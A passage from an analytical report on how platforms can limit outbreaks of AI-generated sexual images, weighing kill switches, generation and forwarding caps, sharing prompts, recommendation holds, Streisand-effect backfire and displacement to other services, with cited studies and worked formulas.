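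| What the company turns off | Abuse that can continue | Legitimate use lost | Needs a classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging other people's accounts | Abuse of uploaded photographs | Quick pictures of friends who would agree | No |
| Image replies in public threads | Images made in private and posted by hand | Public pictures from the chatbot | No |
| Editing of photographs | Images of people the model can draw from a name or description | Photo repair, new backgrounds | No |
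| All images of people | Whatever the detector misses | Portraits, crowd scenes, many adverts | Yes |
| All image generation | None with new images from this generator | Every picture | No |
| The whole chatbot | None with new images from this generator | Pictures, text answers, translation and code | No |

Google's pause shows the drawback of basing a switch on what a picture contains. To refuse images of people but allow landscapes, a system has to recognise which requests will produce a person. This is far easier than judging whether somebody consented, but the system can still get it wrong. A switch based on how a request is made, such as whether it includes a photograph, is more reliable because software can check this without interpreting the request.

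For Grok, the best choice in early January would probably have been to disable photo editing in the generator itself, which would have turned it off everywhere users could reach it. The typical victim was a woman whose picture was already on X, and Bouchaud had found few public figures among the images. Users could still have made pictures from text alone. Some of these would have been sexual images of celebrities, which X could have tackled by blocking names or using a filter while editing stayed off.

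A company that isn't sure it has found every way users can make the abusive images should start with a broad shutdown and narrow it as it learns more. It could turn off all image generation for the first few hours, then restore text-to-image generation once engineers have confirmed that it won't accept photographs.

### Why companies must build switches before launch

Software teams commonly control functions with a "feature flag", a setting that a running program checks before it offers a function. They can turn the function off by changing the setting, without writing or releasing new code. For an emergency, the flag has to be on the servers that run the generator, because hiding a button in the newest version of an app leaves the function available to people with older versions.

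The flag works only if engineers have separated the harmful function from the harmless ones. If tagged accounts, uploaded photographs and plain text all reach the generator as the same kind of request, the company must choose between turning everything off and leaving everything on. Separating them during an outbreak takes time, and the abuse can continue while engineers work. At the rate that Conger and colleagues estimated for Grok, about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, another 50,000 would have been generated during six hours of engineering work.

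Each product that depends on a generator makes it harder to shut down. When Meta withdrew tagging, it had not yet opened Muse Image to advertisers. PPC Land reported that more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's other AI tools for making adverts by the end of March 2026. Once paying customers rely on the same model, turning it off could interrupt their campaigns, and managers will hesitate. Before launch, engineers can give each dependent product a fallback, such as an older model or an ordinary photo effect, so that it keeps working when the generator is off. They also need to test the shutdown on the live service and check every way of reaching the generator, so that they can find any they missed before an emergency.

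A shutdown doesn't remove existing images, so the company also needs a record of which function made each image and whose account or photograph it used. Meta has a similar system for people who volunteer their likeness, which lets them find and delete generated media that includes them. Meta says that deleting the likeness itself leaves existing videos visible. If Meta had kept a similar record for tagged accounts, it could have shown every affected person the images made from their account and let them choose which to remove.

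## Slowing generation and sharing with limits

Limiting how much or how fast people can use a function disrupts ordinary users less than switching it off for everyone, but it usually stops less of the abuse.

A generation cap limits how many images one account can make in a given time. A forwarding cap limits how many people or chats a user can send a message to at once. A sharing prompt adds a step, such as a question or a second click, before a post goes out. A company can also keep suspicious posts out of recommendations until a moderator has looked at them, while still showing them to the author's followers.

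Most people never reach a sensible cap, so caps affect almost only heavy users. A prompt shown before sharing interrupts everyone who shares and changes a small share of their decisions. Keeping suspicious-looking posts out of recommendations affects only the people who posted them, who lose viewers who don't already follow them.

### How small changes in sharing add up

Let *R* be the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces, much like the *n\** that Schneider and Rizoiu estimated for Twitter posts. One original post leads to *R* shares in the first round, *R*² in the second and so on. The total, counting the original, is:

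*1 + R + R² + R³ + …*

After ten rounds of resharing, the total is about 32 if *R* is 1.2 and about 4.6 if *R* is 0.8. When *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total never exceeds 1/(1 − *R*), which is 5 for an *R* of 0.8. When *R* is above 1, the post keeps spreading until there are no new people left to reach or people lose interest.

In a messaging app, *R* is the number of chats each sharer sends the image to, multiplied by the number of new sharers each chat produces. A forwarding cap lowers the first number and a prompt lowers the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 sharers forward an image to 2 chats and the other 10 forward it to 20. The average is 3.8 chats. If each chat produces 0.3 new sharers, *R* is 1.14 and the image spreads. A cap of five chats lowers the average to 2.3 and *R* to 0.69, although it affects only 10 of the 100 sharers.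 A prompt that dissuades one sharer in ten lowers *R* only to 1.03, so the image still spreads.

The next table shows what a 10% cut in *R* achieves from different starting points.

| *R* before and after | Total after ten rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.45 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| 0.95 → 0.855 | 8.6 → 5.7 | 20 → 6.9 |
| 1.05 → 0.945 | 14 → 8.4 | No fixed limit → 18 |
| 2 → 1.8 | 2,047 → 802 | No fixed limit in either case |

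When *R* is 0.5, the image is already dying out, so the cut makes little difference. Near 1, the same cut either removes two-thirds of the eventual total or turns growth into decline. At 2, the image spreads much less in the first ten rounds but keeps growing, so the cut mostly delays the spread. To stop growth, a limit has to reduce *R* by more than 1 − 1/*R*, which is 17% for an *R* of 1.2 and 50% for an *R* of 2.

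A generation cap works differently, because it reduces the number of originals. Halving the originals halves the total whatever *R* is.

### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp can't check pictures on its servers because its encryption prevents it from reading messages, but it can cap forwarding without knowing what a message contains. By 2019 it had lowered its cap from 20 chats at a time to five. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) tested what such a cap could do.

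Researchers joined 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around national elections and mapped which groups shared members. They then simulated a message spreading from one user, with each person who shared it able to send it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups. In their results, they report that low limits slowed the spread about tenfold, but in their conclusion they put the slowdown at up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256. A highly viral message still reached the whole connected network. In the simulation for India, with a limit of five and the rapid posting they had observed there, 60% of users received the message within 200 minutes.

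Delay can still prevent some of the harm. About 80% of the images in the real data circulated for two days or less, so an image that spreads more slowly may lose its appeal before it reaches most people. The researchers also suggest using the extra time to identify a harmful item and disable forwarding for that item alone. But the model may overstate the benefit of a cap. In the model, a user can never send a message to more than five groups, while WhatsApp's cap applied to each act of forwarding, so a persistent user could forward the same message again to more groups.

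WhatsApp's own figures are more encouraging. WhatsApp (2020) said an earlier cap had reduced all forwarding by 25% worldwide. In April 2020 it went further, so that once a message had been forwarded many times, users could send it on to only one chat at a time. Within about two weeks the number of these "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). This is a large effect, but the figure covers only the messages that the cap restricts. It doesn't measure how many fewer people saw a given rumour, or how many users saved a picture and sent it as a new message.

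The cap also slowed harmless messages. WhatsApp acknowledged that people forward useful information, jokes and prayers, and that they had used the app to organise public support for health workers.

### Prompts before sharing

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began prompting people who tapped "retweet" to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reports that retweets fell by 23%, quote tweets rose by 26%, and sharing fell by 20% overall. These percentages imply that of every 100 shares before the change, about 94 were retweets, which fell to 72, and 6 were quote tweets, which rose to 8.

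Sharing fell by 20%, but the prompt may have changed fewer than 20% of individual decisions to share, because each prevented share also prevents later ones. For a post with an *R* of 0.8, lowering *R* by about 5% reduces resharing by a fifth. Some of the fall may also have had other causes, because Twitter compared sharing before and after the change during an unusual month and didn't report a control group.

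Twitter withdrew the prompt on 16 December. It had hoped for more thoughtful commentary, but 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. The prompt failed to improve discussion, but it apparently slowed sharing. A company that uses a prompt in an abuse emergency should judge it by whether it slows sharing.

In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) analysed more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that the change also significantly reduced sharing of the outlets' stories. The reduction was larger for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones, even though the change treated all posts alike.

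Studies differ on how many people a prompt can stop from sharing. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, a 2025 experiment, participants who had chosen to share false posts saw one of several prompts and decided again. Between 66% and 78% still chose to share, depending on the prompt. These were stated intentions, and people may be more careful in a study than on their phones. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, which reports two field studies, argues that measures aimed at individuals lead few users to share less unwanted content, and that earlier field studies found little or no change.

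The wording of a prompt matters as well as the interruption it causes. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. They compared an extra confirmation click, fact-checks, a request to consider the content carefully and a general warning about misinformation. The warning worked best, reducing the sharing of false news and increasing the sharing of true news.

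More demanding steps can have larger effects. The neighbourhood network Nextdoor replaced an open text box for reporting "suspicious persons" with questions about behaviour and clothing, and refused reports that described a person only by race. Racial profiling fell by 75%, but users abandoned 50% more reports, according to *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026). Some of the abandoned reports were probably genuine. The figures come from Nextdoor's unpublished internal tests.

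### Combining several weak measures

None of these limits has to stop an outbreak alone. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) fitted a model of spread to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation about the 2020 US election, then simulated the bursts again with different measures in place. In the model, posts reach the followers of whoever shares them, attention fades over time, and the remaining attention determines how many people post next.

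| Simulated measure | Reduction in total posts |
|---|---|
| Prompt that reduces sharing by 10% | 26% |
| Prompt that reduces sharing by 20% | 40% |
| 10% cut in virality after four hours, for every burst | 45% |
| Removal of all matching posts after four hours | 56% |
| Modest combination | 53% |

In the model, a 10% cut in virality does almost as much as outright removal. That cut is a much stronger intervention than a prompt that dissuades one sharer in ten, because the number of posts grows exponentially with virality and the cut applies again in every five-minute step. The 45% figure also assumes that the platform notices every burst within four hours.

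The modest combination makes more realistic assumptions. It includes the 10% prompt, a cut in virality for only 5% of the content, removal of a fifth of that content, and bans for repeat offenders who are verified or have large followings. Since the cut and the removals affect so little content, most of the improvement over the prompt alone probably comes from the bans. This supports measures aimed at the most active accounts.

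Nobody has tested these predictions experimentally, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Twitter may already have been using some of the measures when they collected their data. The finding that several mild measures together can work about as well as one harsh measure is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### Facebook's "break the glass" measures

Facebook tried a combination of "break the glass" measures around the same election, including caps on group invitations, an attempt to stop recommending political groups, and lower visibility for posts that its software flagged as likely to incite violence.

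Two studies found that misinformation spread less while the measures were in force. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between November 2020 and March 2021, a period that overlaps with 63 temporary changes to the news feed. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed how about a billion posts spread. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false and that users had reshared at least 100 times averaged 770 reshares before the measures intensified in October, 495 while they were strongest, 572 after Facebook relaxed many of them in December, and 534 after it tightened them again in January.

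The numbers changed as one would expect if the measures worked. But the political news changed over the same months, the dates are approximate, and the number of large misinformation cascades had been falling since July, well before October. Facebook also made so many changes at once that outsiders can't tell which ones mattered.

Facebook's cap on group invitations clearly fell short. Facebook limited group members to 100 invitations a day before the 2020 US election, then lowered the limit to 30 as "Stop the Steal" groups, which falsely claimed that Donald Trump had won, multiplied after it. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that the groups still grew substantially. An internal Facebook report quoted by Gizmodo found that 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. Many of them ran related groups and seemed to be cooperating. Even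 with a limit of 30, a thousand organisers can send 30,000 invitations a day, and people who find a group themselves don't need an invitation.

Facebook also slowed "deep reshares", posts that reach people through a chain of shares from accounts they may not know. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist estimated that controlling these would reduce political misinformation in links by 25% and halve the photos carrying it. Some staff wanted to make the control permanent. A company spokesman told NPR that Facebook used it sparingly because it reduced "completely benign speech" just as much.

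#### The dispute over lifting them

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, said the company turned the measures off as soon as the election was over "to prioritize growth over safety". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that an internal spreadsheet listed as many as 22 measures that Facebook had rolled back at some point after the vote. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021) replied that Facebook had eased some measures gradually, as warning signs such as spikes in reported content returned to earlier levels, and had kept many in place until the inauguration. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 on Facebook's handling of the measures.

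Both accounts can be true, since Facebook lifted some measures and kept others, including the cap on invitations. The disagreement is over whether Facebook watched the right signs. User reports can return to normal while a hostile group keeps growing, because members who agree with its posts have little reason to report them. Reports would also be an unreliable sign of fake nudes shared in a private group, where the victim may not know the images exist. The rise in average reshares from 495 to 572 after the December rollback somewhat supports Haugen's view that Facebook relaxed too early, although it can't show that the rollback contributed to the riot.

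### Holding unreviewed posts out of recommendations

A hold is more selective than a general cap. The platform's software detects signs of possible abuse, such as a sudden burst of reports, and stops recommending the post until someone has reviewed it. The software doesn't need to be as accurate as a system that deletes posts, because a mistake only reduces the post's reach for a few hours. For breaking news, though, a few hours can be most of the time that a post is useful.

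Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed such a rule for possibly illegal content in Britain. Facebook had a similar rule for posts that might be false, showing them to fewer people until fact-checkers had seen them. Meta ended it around August 2024, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*.

For several weeks around an election, Twitter showed personalised trending topics only after staff had added a description or a representative post, and user reports about trends fell significantly. Part of that fall must reflect the smaller number of trends shown. Twitter also stopped using likes from accounts a user followed as a reason to recommend posts, and found no significant change in the prevalence of misinformation. In an abuse emergency, platforms should therefore hold back the suspicious material itself, since removing one type of recommendation for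 all content may achieve little. Having staff check trends before they appeared could have kept "Taylor Swift AI" off X's trending list in January 2024.

Recommendations matter most where people would not otherwise come across the material. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026) compared low and high amplification in several kinds of simulated network. In networks of tight clusters with few links between them, high amplification raised the peak share of users spreading a false story from 55% to 83%. Keeping an image out of recommendations may therefore confine it to the community where it started. This would help a woman whose abuser wants strangers to see the image, but it would not help a pupil whose image is spreading among classmates.

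### How far the evidence applies to AI-generated abuse

Almost all of this research concerns misinformation, and abuse differs from it in ways that cut both for and against limits.

Reducing exposure to misinformation doesn't necessarily change what people believe. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, published in 2026, reports a field experiment that cut users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%, with no measurable effect on their attitudes. With an intimate image, however, being seen is itself the harm, so each view that a limit prevents directly benefits the victim.

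An image can do its full damage without going viral. If a pupil posts a fake nude to a group chat of 30 classmates, everyone whose opinion the victim fears may see it before anyone forwards it. With no forwarding, *R* is zero, and even WhatsApp's strictest forwarding cap, one chat at a time, would allow the original post. Only a measure that stops the image from being made or sent at all would help.

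Resharing also doesn't account for all the views of a picture that goes viral. The most popular Swift image on X had about 45 million views and 24,000 reposts, or nearly 1,900 views for each repost. Many of these views probably came through recommendations, search or accounts with large followings. A prompt that reduced reposts by 20% might therefore have reduced views by much less.

The effect of prompts should also depend on why people share. Someone who shares an image out of shock or curiosity may stop if a message points out that the woman in it did not consent. The same message should be less likely to stop someone who wants to humiliate her, because that person already knows she didn't consent. The experiments described above tested prompts about accuracy, emotion or careless sharing, so they can't show how many people share out of shock or curiosity.

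*R* can also describe the spread of a practice, such as the requests to Grok. In that case, *R* is the number of people who start making images because they saw one person's results. Keeping Grok's public replies out of recommendations would have lowered *R*. A generation cap would also have lowered it by leaving fewer examples on display.

### Heavy users and multiple accounts

Generation caps are most useful when a few accounts make most of the images. Suppose that in one day 950 accounts make 2 abusive images each and 50 accounts make 100 each, or 6,900 in total. A cap of five images a day cuts the total to 2,150, a fall of 69%, while affecting only 50 of the 1,000 accounts. But if each account targets a different woman, the number of victims stays at 1,000.

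The Grok evidence suggests that the abuse came from both prolific accounts and many occasional users. CIR found that prolific accounts made a substantial share of the requests it collected, but the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users, an average of fewer than 2.5 each. The true average was higher, because a sample misses most of what a heavy user makes. Still, a cap loose enough for ordinary use would have left thousands of people able to make an image or two.

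A cap also gives people a reason to open more accounts. Someone with ten accounts and a limit of five images on each can make 50. A company can make this harder by giving new accounts a lower limit, or by applying a single limit to all accounts that share a phone number or payment card. One advantage of a paywall is that it gives the company card details to match. CIR recommends extra review or temporary restrictions for new accounts that make many sexual requests. But many of the most prolific Grok users had older accounts, so limits on new accounts are useful only alongside limits for everyone else.

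A cap on each account also fails when many people target the same person. If 200 people each make three images of one woman, they produce 600 images without anyone reaching a limit of five. A platform could instead cap how many times all users together can alter one photograph, or how many generated images can appear beneath one post. It could enforce either cap without judging what the images show, and people editing their own photographs would rarely reach the limit. An abuser could restart the count for a photograph by uploading a slightly changed copy, but that would not restart the count of images beneath the victim's own post.

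No cap is acceptable as the only protection against images that are illegal to make. A limit of five images a day still lets each account make five sexual images of a child every day, so the generator has to refuse all such requests.

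## Checking whether the measure draws attention to the abuse

A restriction that keeps some people from seeing abusive images can send others looking for them. Before Barbra Streisand sued over a photograph of her house, people had downloaded it only six times, including twice by her own lawyers. Jansen and Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* reports more than 420,000 downloads within a month of the publicity. A backfire matters most to victims if more people see the images, which is harder to measure than public interest.

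### How hiding something can advertise it

News reports about a block reach people who had never heard of the images, and can also show them how to get around the block. CTV News' *Searches for Taylor Swift on X come up empty* reported both the block and which ways of typing her name still worked. Other people become curious because they notice that something is missing. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that censorship is interesting in itself and that it suggests the hidden information is worth knowing.

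Resentment of censorship can also draw attention to the censored material. Jansen and Martin say powerful censors try to limit outrage by hiding the censorship, disparaging its target, misrepresenting what they did, using official procedures that look fair, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. Opponents provoke outrage by exposing the censorship and defending its target. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a court order that barred the British press from reporting a parliamentary question about toxic waste or mentioning the order itself. Twitter users identified the company and the question overnight, and Trafigura withdrew the order by midday.

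People should resent censorship less when the hidden material is a fake nude. In a political case, the underdog is usually the person being censored, but here it is the woman in the picture. Taylor Swift's fans, for example, tried to bury the fake images of her rather than spread them. Users who can no longer run a search or use an image tool may still resent the company, especially if it doesn't explain the restriction.

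### Habits that outlast a block

People who learn to get around a restriction for harmless reasons still know how to do it later. Hobbs and Roberts studied this in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2017), after China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China from the weeks before and after the block.

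The average number of people posting each day in this sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier number. Those still posting must have been using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. One VPN rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China. The number of new Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600% that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Views of blocked political pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia also rose.

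Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect" rather than a Streisand effect, because Instagram lost users and the block attracted no new ones. People used to Instagram got a VPN to keep using it, and the VPN also gave them access to everything else that China had blocked. Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and users are unlikely to be punished.

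A name block could have a smaller effect of the same kind. A fan who learns a way around the block to look up concert dates still knows it after the company narrows the block to abusive phrases. Shutting down an image generator could have a larger effect, because people who only wanted harmless pictures may find another generator with weaker safeguards and keep using it.

### Interest in the event and views of the images

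A jump in searches for a victim's name shows that people are interested in the event. They may want to see the images, but they may also want to read the news or find out why an earlier search failed.

In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) measured both searches for a harassment forum and visits to it when technology companies tried to force it offline in 2022. After a security provider dropped the forum, worldwide searches for it rose about sevenfold, while traffic to its sites at most roughly doubled. Anyone who used searches to estimate visits would have greatly overestimated how much the action backfired.

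The surge lasted only a few days, and the forum's activity and traffic later settled at about half their earlier levels. Six days at half the usual traffic would offset three days of doubled traffic. An outbreak of fake nudes may not last long enough for a later drop to offset the surge. If most of the views come in the first few days, a short surge can add more views than the block later prevents.

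Whether a block backfires overall depends on how much it stops as well as how much interest it creates. Let *s* be the share of views that the block would prevent if interest stayed the same, and *b* the proportional rise in interest that it causes. Compared with no block, total views become:

*(1 − s) × (1 + b)*

A block that stops a share *s* of views does more harm than good if it raises interest by more than *s*/(1 − *s*). A block that stops half of the views backfires only if it more than doubles interest, but one that stops 10% backfires if interest rises by more than about 11%. As an invented example, if search accounts for 20% of an image's remaining views and 40% of searchers get around a name block, the block prevents 12% of views, and a rise in interest of about 14% would cancel the benefit. A block that stops few views is therefore much more likely to backfire than one that stops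 most of them, even if both get the same news coverage.

### Delisted articles and flagged tweets

Since 2014, people in the European Union have been able to ask Google to remove links from search results for their name. Several British news organisations responded by publishing lists of the articles that Google had delisted. Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, used these lists to test whether the publicity had drawn attention to the people who made the requests. They identified 80 of these people from 283 articles, then compared how often others searched for or tweeted their names in the two months before and after republication.

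Google's public search data covered only 22 of the 80 people. Searches rose for 10 of them and fell for 12. Twitter data covered 44 people, and mentions rose for 20 and fell for 24. These splits are close to what chance would produce. Half of the people whose Twitter mentions rose had none in the earlier period, so a single tweet was enough to count as a rise. A few people had large increases, but Xue and colleagues caution that these may be random.

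The lists identified the articles but not the people who had asked for the removals, and Xue and colleagues think that naming them might have backfired much more. The lack of search data for the other 58 people suggests that few strangers looked them up before or after. But searches by neighbours or colleagues could still have risen slightly, which could be very harmful if the hidden material were an intimate image.

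*Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,149 of Trump's political tweets from November 2020 to early January 2021. Twitter put a warning label on 303, blocked or severely restricted 16, and left 830 alone. The 16 restricted tweets soon stopped spreading on Twitter. People posted the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit more often than they posted those from the other tweets, but the restrictions may not have been the reason. The labelled tweets spread further on Twitter than the untouched ones.

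Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter may have restricted the tweets that would have spread most anyway. Their data give this explanation some support. The 16 restricted tweets gained retweets faster than the others during their first hour, and Twitter typically acted within that hour, so the restricted tweets were probably more popular from the start. Some people may also have posted the messages elsewhere in protest or because they couldn't share them on Twitter. The study can't separate these causes, and 16 tweets from one president are a weak basis for predicting what happens to intimate images.

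### Why famous backfires are a poor guide

Most people can name a few famous backfires but no successful cover-ups, because a successful cover-up goes unnoticed. Jansen and Martin point out that a collection of backfires has no control group, and that the powerful side usually wins in everyday life. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 restrictions backfire, and that all 10 make the news, along with 10 of the 990 that don't backfire. Half of the restrictions people hear about will then be backfires, although only 1% of all restrictions backfire.

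Results from a broader sample are less alarming. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, examined 165 bans of 101 public figures, comparing people already banned with people banned later. They estimate that after a year the bans had reduced Google searches for these people by 63% and views of their Wikipedia pages by 43%. The effect was roughly 60% smaller for the third of people who had attracted the most attention before being banned.

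The study drew its sample from Reddit posts about bans, which left out bans that nobody noticed, and attention still fell. This weakens the claim that restrictions usually backfire. But the study's percentages don't apply to fake nudes, because a ban also takes away the banned person's means of self-promotion, whereas abusers can still promote the images after a victim's name is blocked.

Roberts's research on China suggests that even small obstacles deter most people. VPNs were legal there in 2014 and not very hard to get, yet earlier studies estimated that only 3–15% of Chinese internet users evaded censorship. Hobbs and Roberts calculate that Twitter use per internet user was about 65 times higher in Hong Kong than in mainland China, where Twitter was blocked. Roberts told Stanford CIS that internet users are mostly impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach can greatly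 affect what they read.

*Censorship is Futile* (2014), which examines national blocks in Pakistan and Turkey, takes the opposite view, although it concedes that the Streisand effect is "by no means a panacea" against censorship. The two views are easier to reconcile if the outcome depends on how much people want the blocked material. Regular users of a popular site have a strong reason to get around a block, while someone mildly curious about a fake picture is more likely to give up after an error message.

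### When a backfire is likely

The research suggests four conditions that make a backfire more likely.

| Condition | Effect | Swift's name on X | A little-known woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, visible block | People notice and ask why | Yes, and it made the news in several countries | Hardly visible unless the company announces it |
| Famous target | News reaches a large audience | Yes | Only known locally, such as at school or work |
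| Easy alternative route | Curious people can still find the images | Yes, on X and elsewhere | Often, through group chats |
| Existing habit of use | Regular users have a reason to learn a way around | Yes, among fans | Rarely, except among friends or customers |

The Swift block met all four conditions, but the story had already been in the news for days, so most of the people likely to be curious had probably heard about the images. The block could still have led some of them to search for the images, but fewer people could have first learned of the images from it than on the first morning.

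Quietly blocking a little-known woman's name is unlikely to draw attention to the abuse, but an announcement can. Suppose that 40 pupils have seen a fake nude of a classmate and the head teacher then condemns it in front of 1,000 others. If 5% of them search for the image and find it, its audience grows from 40 to 90. The head teacher could instead speak about fake images in general and deal privately with the pupils who have this one.

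### Did the block on Swift's name backfire?

No published analysis establishes whether the measure draws attention to the abuse. Statista's *Interest in "Taylor Swift AI" on Google search* (2024) shows that worldwide searches for the phrase rose sharply in the last week of January, and attributes the rise to the images rather than the block. The data are weekly and scaled relative to the highest week, so they don't show how many searches there were or on which day interest peaked.

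Statista's *Countries and regions with the highest interest in "Taylor Swift AI"* covers 21–27 January, and news outlets reported the block on the 27th, so most of that week's searches must have come before the block became news. Searches for Swift's name alone are even less useful. Wright (2024), in *X blocks Taylor Swift searches amid AI surge of fake graphic images*, calls Swift the most talked-about woman on the internet that Sunday, when her boyfriend's football team reached the Super Bowl.

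Timing can mislead in other cases too. Posts on a forum board where people request fake nudes rose after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, but *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that the forum had been offline until three days before the vote.

X could come much closer to an answer with its own logs. It would need hourly views of the known abusive images before, during and after the block, broken down by whether viewers came from search, a feed, a direct link or another website. If the block backfired, views from the other routes should have risen soon after news of it broke, and by more than views from search fell. X could also count how many people began searching for versions of the name that evaded the block, and how many of them then opened an abusive image rather than a post about football.

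X would still have to estimate how many views there would have been without the block. It could project the decline in views from the hours just before the block, or compare its views with those on a service that did not block searches for Swift. Some of the images had spread to Facebook, according to PBS NewsHour's *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024). The comparison would be imperfect because news of X's block could also have raised interest on other services, but a sudden rise on several services within hours of the news would suggest that the block backfired.

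### How to announce a restriction

X's error message hid the reason for the block, but anyone could see that there was one because other searches worked. Viral posts then claimed that Musk was hiding a picture of Swift with pro-Biden biscuits, and the fact-checking site Snopes had to explain the real reason. A notice plainly explaining the block would have made the rumour less plausible.

Roberts told Stanford CIS that visible censorship can attract people to banned information because it signals that a government has something to hide. This is a serious argument against a notice, since a false error message might create less curiosity than an honest one. But when the victim is as famous as Swift, reporters will discover the block within hours, so the company will get the publicity anyway and also look evasive.

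A notice that mentions sexual images would harm a little-known woman, because every employer or neighbour who looked her up would learn that such images exist. The company can avoid this by using the same neutral wording for every restricted search, whether the cause is spam, impersonation or abuse. "We are showing fewer results for this search while we review reports" is true and reveals very little. The notice can link to a general explanation of the company's rules and a way to appeal.

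Neither the notice nor any press statement should repeat the words people use to find the images. "Taylor Swift AI" had already trended on X, so an announcement containing the phrase would have shown readers what to search for. X's early statement about removing the images, which Snopes quotes, avoided this because it neither named Swift nor described the pictures. The company should also remove such phrases from search suggestions and trending topics before any announcement.

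Before announcing a block, the company should test it for obvious gaps, because reporters will test it too and may publish what they find. If the company can't close the gaps in time, it should still introduce the block on schedule but delay the announcement.

The company should also consult the person depicted before speaking publicly about her case. She may want the company to state clearly that the images are fake, or not to mention her at all. She may also need a few hours to tell her family or employer before they hear about the images from someone else. If the company can't reach her, it can confirm to reporters that it has restricted some searches, without naming her.

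## Checking where the abuse goes instead

When a service stops giving people abusive images, they can give up, find a way round the restriction or go to another service. The company has to distinguish between the last two because it can deal with workarounds on its own service but has little power over other services.

Reddit faced both evasion and displacement in 2015, when it banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers that ridiculed pictures of overweight people. Some members evaded the ban by opening copycat forums on Reddit. Reddit banned some of these and the rest died out within weeks, according to *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017). Other members regrouped on Voat, a rival site outside Reddit's control.

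Evasion usually shows up in a company's own logs, because people keep sending altered versions of a blocked request. Displacement, where users move to another generator, leaves almost no trace, because those users look the same in the logs as users who have lost interest. A company therefore can't tell from a fall in abuse on its own service how much abuse has stopped altogether.

The two can also overlap. Ding and colleagues describe a Telegram channel where thousands of people worked on getting round Grok's safeguards. This was evasion, but xAI would have had to look outside its own products to find out how they did it. People who switched from Grok's account on X to its separate app are another borderline case, best treated as evasion because the same corporate group could have restricted both.

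### Estimating the net effect

A simple formula combines how much abuse moves with how harmful it is after the move:

*N = A × (1 − d × k)*

*A* is the amount of abuse the measure stops on the original service, after allowing for evasion, and *d* is the share of that abuse that moves elsewhere. *k* is the harm done by each moved item compared with an item on the original service, and *N* is the amount of abuse prevented overall.

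Suppose a measure stops 100,000 abusive images and people make half of them elsewhere. If each moved image does a fifth as much harm, perhaps because few people see it, the measure has prevented the harm of 90,000 images. If each does twice as much harm, perhaps because the new site publishes the victim's name and ignores her requests for removal, the measure has not reduced the total harm.

| Share that moves (*d*) | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
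|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.5 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 82,000 | 10,000 | −80,000 |

A measure does more harm than good only if *k* is greater than 1/*d*. If a tenth of the abuse moves, each moved image would have to be more than ten times as harmful as before. *d* can be greater than 1 if people make more images on the new service than on the old one.

Nobody has measured *k* for intimate images, and it must vary from victim to victim. A singer may be better off when a fake moves from a large social network to an obscure forum, but a move from such a forum to a class group chat may leave a pupil in that class worse off. The formula is therefore most useful for working out how bad displacement would have to be to cancel the benefit.

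### The closure of MrDeepfakes

The closest study of displacement in AI-generated sexual images concerns MrDeepfakes, a specialist site that hosted fake sexual videos, mainly of famous women, and had a forum where people discussed and commissioned them. By November 2023 it held about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024).

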